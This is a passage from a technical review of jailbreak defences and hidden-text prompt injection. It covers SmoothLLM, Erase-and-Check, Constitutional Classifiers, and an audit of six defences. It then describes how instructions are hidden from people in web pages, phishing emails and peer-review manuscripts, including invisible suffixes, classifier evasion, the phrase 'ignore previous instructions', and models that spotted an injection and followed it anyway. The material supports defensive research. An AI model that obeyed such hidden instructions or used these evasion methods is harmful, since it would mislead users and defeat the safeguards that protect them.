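Gibberish suffixes are easy to break. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could reduce its success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%.

The SmoothLLM defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fraction $q$ of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers, which for a harmful request will usually be a refusal.

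The guarantee rests on a property that Robey and colleagues call $k$-instability. A suffix has this property if it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If $s$ is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the probability that the defence succeeds is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}s^t(1-s)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if $s$ is 0.8, but only 3.3% of the time if $s$ is 0.2. Voting makes whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy even more likely, whether or not that outcome is safe.

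GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, the attack will fail on nearly every altered copy of the prompt.

A role-play prompt has no suffix to break. Changing one character in ten makes the story harder to read, but a language model can usually still follow it. Enough changes would destroy any text, so the prompt might count as $k$-unstable for some very large $k$. But if $k$ is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM changes, then $s$ is zero, and the theorem, though still correct, guarantees only a zero probability of success.

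In experiments, SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four models it reduced the rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. The theorem does not explain this reduction, since PAIR's prompts don't depend on a fragile suffix. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to SmoothLLM and found that the adapted version did no better than the original. It still searched for suffixes, so the test could not show what a fluent attacker might achieve.

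The defence also has drawbacks for ordinary users, because the model has to produce $N$ answers for each prompt and the altered characters can make it misunderstand a harmless question. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss of accuracy, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random typos with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries.

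### Erase-and-Check and removable blocks

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) limited how much text the attacker could add, but not how noticeable it could be. Like Jain and colleagues, they saw no need for a jailbreak to be imperceptible.

Their method, Erase-and-Check, uses a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal, until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt. For example, if an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a 16-token request, the filter checks the original request alone after 20 removals.

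This gives a guarantee for every suffix $z$ of at most $d$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{Erase-and-Check}(P+z)]\ge \mathbb{E}_P[\text{Filter}(P)]$$

Here $P$ is a harmful request drawn from a collection, and each function equals 1 if it flags the text and 0 if not. Erase-and-Check therefore catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches plain ones. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 plain requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 in its test. Kumar and colleagues did not need to test any attacks to establish these as minimum rates for attacked requests, because the proof covers every suffix up to the length limit.

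The guarantee takes more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because the method has to try every combination of removals. With the smaller classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. The suffix version passed at least 97% of harmless prompts, but these were simple requests written by ChatGPT, each about 15 tokens long. Longer and more varied messages might cause more false alarms.

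The guarantee applies only if the added text fits within $d$ tokens and removing it leaves a request that the filter recognises as harmful. A fluent jailbreak can fail both conditions. The invented setting may be hundreds of tokens long, and the attacker may never state the request plainly. If the plain request comes at the end, Erase-and-Check removes it first and leaves the story. Like a certificate against small pixel changes, the proof remains valid but covers only the attacks it describes.

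### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues tested these assumptions with the 100 fluent prompts that their perplexity filter had failed to flag. They took the prompts from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own. One prompt, for instance, is a request to answer as a group of fictional plane-crash survivors. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and used a guard model to judge the answers. Three people checked a subset of its judgements.

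Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes and what they would expect if fluent attacks violated that assumption. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often as with no defence. For Erase-and-Check, they predicted that the success rate would not depend on how much text the defence erased.

The researchers tested five defences on single prompts: SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check, a perplexity filter, Semantic Smoothing and Self-Denoised Smoothing. Semantic Smoothing is the paraphrasing method by Ji and colleagues. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps. Both produce seven versions of the prompt and take a vote. The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so the researchers tested it with a different kind of attack. The table gives the success rates for single prompts.

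| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
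| **Average** | **13.3%** | **15.2%** | **13.2%** | **10.7%** | **16.0%** | **11.5%** |

No defence worked consistently. Self-Denoised Smoothing had the best average because it halved the attack success rate on Granite, but it did worse than no defence on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues explain that filling the gaps in a role-play prompt tends to restore the role-play. Similarly, a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning that makes a fluent attack work.

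Erase-and-Check behaved as Pratap and colleagues had predicted. The success rate was the same whether they erased the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, and the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt. They conclude that the attack does not lie in any one part of the text. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, because they erased only from the end. The first half of each prompt always remained, and it may well have contained the invented setting.

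The most surprising result is that the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos make a request look less like the ones Phi-4 learned to refuse, without changing its meaning. If so, more typos should raise the success rate further, but they have not tested this. The increase is statistically significant on its own ($p\approx 0.03$), but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that. Chance alone could easily produce one or two results with a p-value this low.

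Other columns suggest that the success rates are noisy. The perplexity score never crossed its threshold, yet the success rate rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma and fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4. A separate rule based on a token ratio filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, which could explain some of the fall but not the rise, because a filter can only block prompts. Erase-and-Check also only blocks prompts, yet the success rate rose on three models, including from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek. The defence may therefore not be the cause of differences of several percentage points in this audit.

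Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so adding one could not improve their results. The averages therefore mostly reflect Phi-4 and Granite. For those two models, the average attack success rate was 40% with no defence and between 31.5% and 47% with one. The prompts had been public, so developers may have trained the more resistant models to refuse them.

Pratap and colleagues did not adapt the prompts to any of the defences. An attacker who did would probably succeed more often, so the audit does not show how bad the worst case is. But it does show that some attacks violate the defences' assumptions without being designed to. Many of the prompts came from people who were sharing what had worked for them and probably weren't thinking about suffixes or perplexity.

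### Requests split over several turns

For the sixth defence, the researchers split each harmful task over four turns of conversation, so that each message looked harmless. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average. DeepSeek had refused all the single prompts when no defence was in place, but the multi-turn attack succeeded against it in 75.7% of conversations. OLMo was the most resistant, at 5%. The researchers ran this attack only with the monitor in place, so the results do not show whether the monitor helped and cannot be compared with the success rates for single prompts.

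The monitor scores each turn for signs of harm and keeps a running total, much like the entropy detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built for fluent suffixes. It raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations where the attack succeeded (12%) and in 523 of the 3,474 others (15%). Pratap and colleagues call the 523 alarms false, but some of those conversations may have been failed attacks, which a developer might want to know about.

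An earlier evaluation of the same monitoring framework had reported a 93% success rate for the defence. Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in which no single turn looks suspicious. Their version of the monitor may also have been weaker, because the original work did not specify how to combine scores across turns and they had to choose a rule. They also pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language-model scorer. The keyword scorer is likely to miss reworded requests, so the pooled figure could understate the language model's performance.

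### Judging content instead of style

A developer can also use a guard model, such as Llama Guard, to check whether a conversation contains harmful content, however it is written. When Zhang and colleagues ran Adversarial Decoding without trying to evade Llama Guard, the resulting prompts jailbroke the target model 73.5% of the time, but Llama Guard labelled only 6.5% of them as safe. When they optimised the prompts both to jailbreak the target and to pass Llama Guard, 30% did both. Checking content made the attack much harder, but attackers could still adapt their prompts to get past the guard model.

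Anthropic has developed a stronger version of this approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote rules defining permitted and harmful content, used a language model to generate training examples from these rules, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Developers can update the rules when new threats appear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

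Later testing found two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material and have the model reassemble it, so the prompt classifier had no complete request to assess. They could also have the model answer in coded or metaphorical language, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt. Both classifiers screened for harmful content but had too little context to recognise it.

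Such disguises can make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

To address these failures, the researchers built a classifier that judges each answer together with the prompt. They paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. Because they found only two in the new system, the true improvement could be considerably larger or smaller. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the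 old pair.

The final version first screens every conversation with a small classifier that uses calculations the main model has already made, and it sends only suspicious conversations to a check that needs more computation. Overall, it uses less than a fortieth of the computation needed by the classifier that judged whole exchanges. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations. The original system would have refused 0.38%, and the whole-prompt perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested would have wrongly flagged about 6.3%, if their test prompts resembled real traffic.

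In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An earlier two-stage version had also passed this test, but experts outside the paid testing programme broke it after substantial effort with automated tools. These results apply only to the weapons topics in the classifiers' rules. A developer who judges content no longer has to predict an attack's wording, but still has to decide in advance which content is harmful.

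*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests. The attack succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's prompt classifier, using only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The finished prompts are hard to stop one at a time, but the search for them triggers many flags. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring groups of queries as well as single conversations. A developer could then suspend an account after a run of flagged attempts, before the search was complete, although an attacker might respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

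## Hidden text that models read and people do not see

As Jain and colleagues argued, nobody inspects the prompts that people send to a chatbot. But a user can open the same email that an assistant is summarising, so an attacker who plants an instruction in that email has good reason to hide it. Text can be easier to hide than noise in a picture or a recording, because some characters don't appear on the screen.

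### What the screen shows and what the model receives

Emails and web pages arrive as code, which an email program or browser turns into what people see. An AI assistant typically receives the code itself or plain text extracted from it. An attacker can exploit any difference between what the screen shows and what the assistant receives.

The simplest way to hide text from people is to style it, for example by making it white on a white background or one pixel high. The text is still in the page's code and usually in the extracted text. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that site owners used white-on-white text to influence search engines 25 years ago.

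Another method is to hide text in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments in the code, metadata for search engines, and HTTP headers, which are lines of information a server sends ahead of the page.

The third method uses the characters themselves. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no visible form:

- Zero-width characters control things like where a line may break and how neighbouring letters join.
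- Tag characters are an invisible copy of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Their original purpose was to label the language of a text.
- Variation selectors change how the previous character looks, for example by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. After an ordinary letter they have no visible effect.

A language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, converts these characters into tokens just as it does with visible ones.

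| Where the instruction is | On the screen | In the page's source code | In extracted plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or one-pixel text | Hidden | Visible | Usually included |
| Page comment | Hidden | Visible | Usually left out |
| HTTP header | Hidden | Not there | Left out |
| Tag characters | Hidden | Usually hidden | Included unless a program removes them |

Software is supposed to display Unicode tag characters as nothing, but some commenters on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reported that their computers showed something.

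Chang and colleagues judge visibility against an inspection view that also includes any assistive technology. A screen reader for blind people may read aloud white-on-white text that a sighted person would miss.

### From disrupted software to hidden instructions

*Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2021) showed that invisible changes to a text could make machine translation, search engines and detectors of toxic comments work less well. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the methods as zero-width characters, letters that look alike, and control characters that delete or reorder text. The threat model was close to the one for images, since the attacker altered an existing text in ways a reader would not see and did not use the invisible characters to spell out a message.

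In January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside published a prompt injection written entirely in tag characters (Robust Intelligence, 2024). Later that year, Johann Rehberger used tag characters to make Microsoft Copilot leak personal information through hidden links.

Chang and colleagues describe a more recent attack using a "skill", a file of instructions that a user installs to teach an AI agent a task. The attacker took a legitimate skill about security practices from a collection curated by OpenAI and added instructions in tag characters. When a user ran the altered skill in Claude, the hidden text directed Claude to execute the attacker's command. The user chose to install the file and could have read all of it first without seeing the command.

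### Invisible suffixes

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks. Earlier attacks on chatbots had all added visible text to the harmful request, such as a story or a gibberish suffix. Gao and colleagues built their suffix entirely from variation selectors, so the prompt looks identical to the original request.

The search resembles the one for gibberish suffixes but does not use the model's gradient. It starts with a random string of 800 selectors (1,200 for one model) and repeatedly changes ten adjacent selectors, keeping a change if it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure". When a suffix works for one request, the search uses it as a starting point for requests that have not yet succeeded. Reusing suffixes helps because there are only 256 selectors and most turn into a fixed block of three or four tokens, so there are far fewer options than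 in a search over a whole vocabulary.

The researchers tested 50 harmful requests on four open models:

| Model | Request alone | Random selectors added | Optimised selectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are only weak evidence about current ones. They do show that an effective suffix can be invisible, although researchers had generally assumed it had to be visible.

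A jailbreaker gains little from this, though, because the harmful request is still in plain view. A moderator who reads the prompt will recognise the request, even if they can't tell why the model answered it. A program could also easily count 800 variation selectors after an ordinary sentence. Invisibility is more useful to someone who hides an instruction from the user, and Gao and colleagues report that their method extends to prompt injection.

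### Reading a hidden instruction and following it

A model that receives tokens for invisible characters may not understand them, or may understand but ignore them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this with 30 trivia questions. Each question included a hidden instruction to give a specific wrong answer, such as "VIOLET".

Graves encoded the instructions in two ways. The first uses Tag characters, with one invisible character per letter. The second writes each letter as eight binary digits, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters.

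Graves also tested every model with different amounts of help. In the first condition, the model received no hint. In the second, the system prompt included a hint that certain characters encoded a hidden instruction, and in the third, the model received the full decoding rules. In the last, it again received the full rules, and the hidden text included a command to ignore all previous instructions. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers from five models. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all conditions with hidden text.

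| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program to decode the characters, so it doesn't have to recognise them from their tokens. But the high rates also depended on the hints. Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. About a quarter of the cases had no hint, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have followed the instruction in roughly 90% or more of the cases that had one.

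Most attackers could not supply these hints. Someone who controls only an email or a web page cannot write to the system prompt, and explaining the code in visible text would give the attack away. Graves notes that an attacker who controls a tool's description might be able to supply them, because some systems include such descriptions in the prompt. It is also debatable whether a model is doing anything wrong when it decodes a message after its system prompt has explained how. Graves uses the results with hints to measure what models can decode, and the results without hints to measure how susceptible they are on their own.

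The test also differs from a real prompt injection because it put the hidden characters in the user's own question. The model therefore had no reason to treat them as coming from someone else.

Each code worked better on a different model. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenisers treat the characters differently but did not test this. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a text could include both codes.

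Graves also found that Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often when told to ignore previous instructions (59.6% of the time, compared with 43.7%). But prompts with that phrase always included full decoding rules, while some of the milder prompts had no hint at all, so the hints may account for the increase.

### Hidden instructions on the live web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang looked for injections that people had put on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive of the web for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches by hand, individually or in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Including some pages from two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

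About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. Just over half of all injections were in HTTP headers, usually one called "X-AI". The researchers loaded the remaining pages in a browser and found that most of those injections were hidden too, commonly by text colour, tiny type or another element placed on top. Overall, about 87% were hidden and only 236 (1.5%) were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that no longer loaded. Excluding those, 98% of the injections were hidden.

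Their definition of "not visible" was broad. It included text whose contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, though most people can read medium-grey text just below that minimum. It may also have included text that a visitor would reach by scrolling. The broad definition affects only the injections in ordinary page text, so it doesn't change the 70% figure.

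The search phrases probably matter more. Someone who writes "ignore all previous instructions" on a public page has a reason to hide it, because visitors would find it strange. An instruction that reads like part of the page would not need hiding, and the search would probably have missed it. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections, and the 87% also applies only to those.

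Site operators, not attackers in the usual sense, had placed 78% of the injections. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated collection, and about 3,100 to identify bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify such instructions as offensive because they corrupt the output, but a site owner might use one just to spoil the data a scraper collects. Only 13 injections were designed to extract secrets, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

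To test whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
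| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that code and snapshots preserve signs that an instruction was hidden, such as its placement in a comment. Plain text removes those signs, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

They also warn that many of the low rates reflect failed runs, in which the input was too long for the model to process. Without these runs, the rates are still only about 1.4% for page code and 0.3% for full responses, so failures do not explain the whole difference. But small models were the easiest to mislead and also the most likely to fail, so leaving out failed runs does not fully correct the comparison. Snapshots of the rendered page caused few failures, but they may leave out some hidden text. The experiment therefore supports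 the explanation based on structural signs but does not establish it.

Noticing an injection did not always protect a model either. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

### Email campaigns

Attackers who email a company's employees have a clearer reason to hide instructions than most site owners do. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, which the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers. They impersonated a cybersecurity company and the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, included an invented chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

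They also contained an instruction for AI agents, which the attacker had hidden in two ways. It was written in tag characters, and it was set in white, one-pixel type inside a box with no height or width. The box also had a setting that tells screen readers to skip it. Someone reading the email or listening to it would not notice the instruction, and someone who opened the source code would probably see an empty box.

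All this concealment may have weakened the attack. In Graves's test, models almost never followed instructions written in tag characters unless they had hints. A defender could also have removed the instruction by deleting just the invisible box or just the tag characters.

Another security company, Barracuda, reported a similar combination on October 7. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the visible part of the email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden part could make an AI assistant present it as urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described a résumé with hidden text instructing a screening program to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Some researchers have hidden similar instructions in manuscripts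 under peer review.

Until recently, most hidden text in email seems to have been meant for security software. Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the injections Sublime Security had seen tried to make an AI security tool classify a malicious email as harmless. An early example, from September 2025, was a fake Booking.com invoice whose hidden text included an instruction to label the email "benign" (SC Media, *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*).

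Hidden text doesn't have to give an instruction. Some phishing emails contain tiny passages about sportswear or a love story, apparently to make the whole message look innocent to a filter. A specialist who had seen dozens of these emails in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". The evidence that attackers are trying hidden text is much stronger than the evidence that it works.

### When hiding gives an attack away

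Khodayari and colleagues suggest that a detector could treat invisible text as a sign of an injection. Hiding text from people can therefore make it easier for a detector to find.

How much this helps depends on how often harmless text is hidden. The odds that a page with hidden text contains an injection are

$$\frac{P(\text{injection}\mid\text{hidden})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{hidden})}=\frac{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{injection})}{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{injection})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

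Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 pages in the web archive, and about 88% of the affected pages in their full collection contained hidden injections. If half of all harmless pages also contain some hidden text, such as a closed menu, a page with hidden text has only about a one in 70,000 chance of containing an injection. If a detector looks for a kind of hiding that occurs on one harmless page in 10,000, about one in 15 flagged pages will contain an injection. A detector should therefore look for unusual kinds of hiding, or for hidden text that reads like an instruction.

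Tag characters are unusual in email, but when Microsoft (2026) searched for any message that contained one, its first rule kept matching harmless emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode builds these three emoji from a plain flag followed by tag characters that spell out the region. After Microsoft excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

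The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all of the second day's messages came from a phishing campaign that offered business loans, which accounted for about 96% of everything the rule flagged.

The researchers were looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants but found none in the messages they sampled. The attackers had instead used invisible characters, a method known for hiding text from people, to hide readable text from software. They put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", so a person still saw the normal word but a filter searching for it might not find it.

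It probably helped them little against Microsoft's own filters, which flagged over 99% of the messages through other checks, such as the reputation of the sender and the links. The invisible characters made the campaign easier to identify, because few ordinary emails contain them. But defenders mostly lost that signal after May 15, when the attackers largely stopped using the characters but continued the broader campaign.

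### Removing hidden text

The most direct defence is to delete invisible characters before a model or filter processes the text. Microsoft recommends this for both attacks, since it would restore "funding" and remove an instruction written in tag characters. Graves suggests doing it in the tokeniser, so the model never receives the hidden text.

However, deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Without its tag characters, the flag of Wales becomes a plain black flag. Many emoji consist of simpler ones connected by a zero-width joiner, so deleting the joiner turns a woman astronaut into a woman and a rocket. In Hindi and other languages that use Indic scripts, joiners affect how letters combine, and deleting them can make words look wrong. The damage would affect people who use such scripts, but someone who writes only plain English would hardly notice it.

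Graves therefore recommends filtering for the patterns that hidden codes produce. A normal word might contain one or two joiners, while even a short instruction in the binary code needs dozens of zero-width characters in a row. An attacker could respond by scattering these characters through a longer text. For tag characters, a filter can keep the sequences that form a valid flag and delete the rest.

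A developer can also clean only the copy that the model receives. The user still sees the correct flags and letters, and the model loses a little information. This works well for summaries, but if the assistant edits the document and saves it, the user's version will lose the removed characters too.

A service can point out hidden characters instead of removing them. GitHub (2025) now warns users when a file contains hidden Unicode text and advises them to open it in an editor that shows the characters. The warning leaves the text intact and suits programmers, who can judge whether the characters belong there. Someone reading an email on a phone is less likely to investigate. Chang and colleagues caution that revealing an instruction does not ensure that a person will understand or reject it.

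### Comparing the screen with the text

A defence that lists known tricks may miss a new one. The alternative is to compare what a person would see with what the model would receive. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and use text recognition to read the words in it. This leaves out white text, one-pixel text and invisible characters without needing a separate rule for each.

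Suppose an email program extracts 300 words from a message, but text recognition finds only 240 in an image of the message as the user sees it. The other 60 are hidden, and the program can delete them or check whether they contain an instruction. It could also give the assistant only the 240 recognised words, so that the assistant and the user read the same text.

Some of those 60 words may be legitimate. Many marketing emails include a hidden line that appears only as a preview in the inbox, and web pages contain descriptions of images for blind visitors. An assistant that reads only a picture of the message or page would miss these. Making a picture of every message also takes more computation than deleting characters, and text recognition makes mistakes, especially with small print and unusual fonts.

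The picture also has to match what the user sees. A website can send one version of a page to AI agents and another to everyone else, so a comparison within the agents' version would find nothing wrong. Text recognition may also read words too faint for people to notice. In 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave reported that prompt injections hidden in screenshots worked on AI browsers that read the picture.

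None of these methods affects a visible instruction. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on an attack that misled an email summariser with an invented conversation and no hidden text, so a cleaning program would have had nothing to remove. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to a supplier's details. That approval can stop a fraudulent transfer whether or not the instruction was hidden, as long as the person checks the details with the supplier and doesn't rely on the assistant's summary.

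## Hidden instructions in papers under peer review

Authors have hidden requests for praise in papers submitted for academic peer review, for language models to read. Conference organisers later used the same technique to catch reviewers who had a language model write their reviews.

### Requests for favourable reviews

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. According to The Japan Times, the papers came from 14 universities in eight countries and were mostly in computer science. The instructions were in white text or extremely small type.

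Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden instructions on one preprint site and none on four others. In ten of the papers, the instructions told the model to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. In the other three, they outlined the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. The true number is probably higher, since an author can hide an instruction in the version under review and remove it before posting the paper.

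The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a November 2024 tweet and a December 2024 paper. Both were meant to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

One author defended the instructions as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper, while these instructions all favoured the author. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, agree that an author could set an honest trap by hiding text that makes a model either refuse to write the review or mark its output so they can recognise it.

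Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics journal paper that contained one. The authors confirmed that they had inserted the instruction, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found another instruction in a preprint by searching the file for the word "ignore". This instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, and was missing from the journal version.

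### Whether the requests worked

Collu and colleagues tested one of the instructions from the 2025 preprints on two papers that a conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each paper with the instruction and five without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses although the instruction told it not to. The test could hardly have shown a large effect because the ratings were already high. The researchers also wrote stronger instructions, which were generally successful.

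*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. The models reviewed the papers with no added instruction, with a simple request for high scores, and with a request for low scores. The table shows how often four of the models gave a rating of "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

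| Model | No instruction | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The hidden requests for low scores are the clearest evidence, because several models already accepted nearly every paper, so requests for high scores could change little. The hidden instructions had little effect on Llama, but more than half of its ratings were not on the conference's scale, so it may have been bad at following instructions in general.

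Keuper placed these requests directly in the text that the models received. In a separate test with PDF files, ChatGPT's website picked up white and tiny text but Gemini's did not, apparently because Gemini's worked from an image of the page. Such an instruction would probably not have affected a reviewer who used Gemini's website at the time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in the main experiment.

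Newer models differ widely in how much hidden instructions affect their ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using a font that displays an instruction in the file as a harmless line to human readers. Among papers that a model had first rated below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the rating of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5% with GPT-5.4. It raised the rating to at least 8 for 71% of these papers with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% with GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may be due to chance, because a paper selected for a low first rating can score higher on a second try even without the instruction. However, the researchers used settings that reduce such variation.

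Lin recommends that journals compare the text of each file with an image of its pages, which would also expose the font trick. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that a detector greatly reduced the effect of hidden instructions, but that attackers regained much of it by writing instructions to evade the detector.

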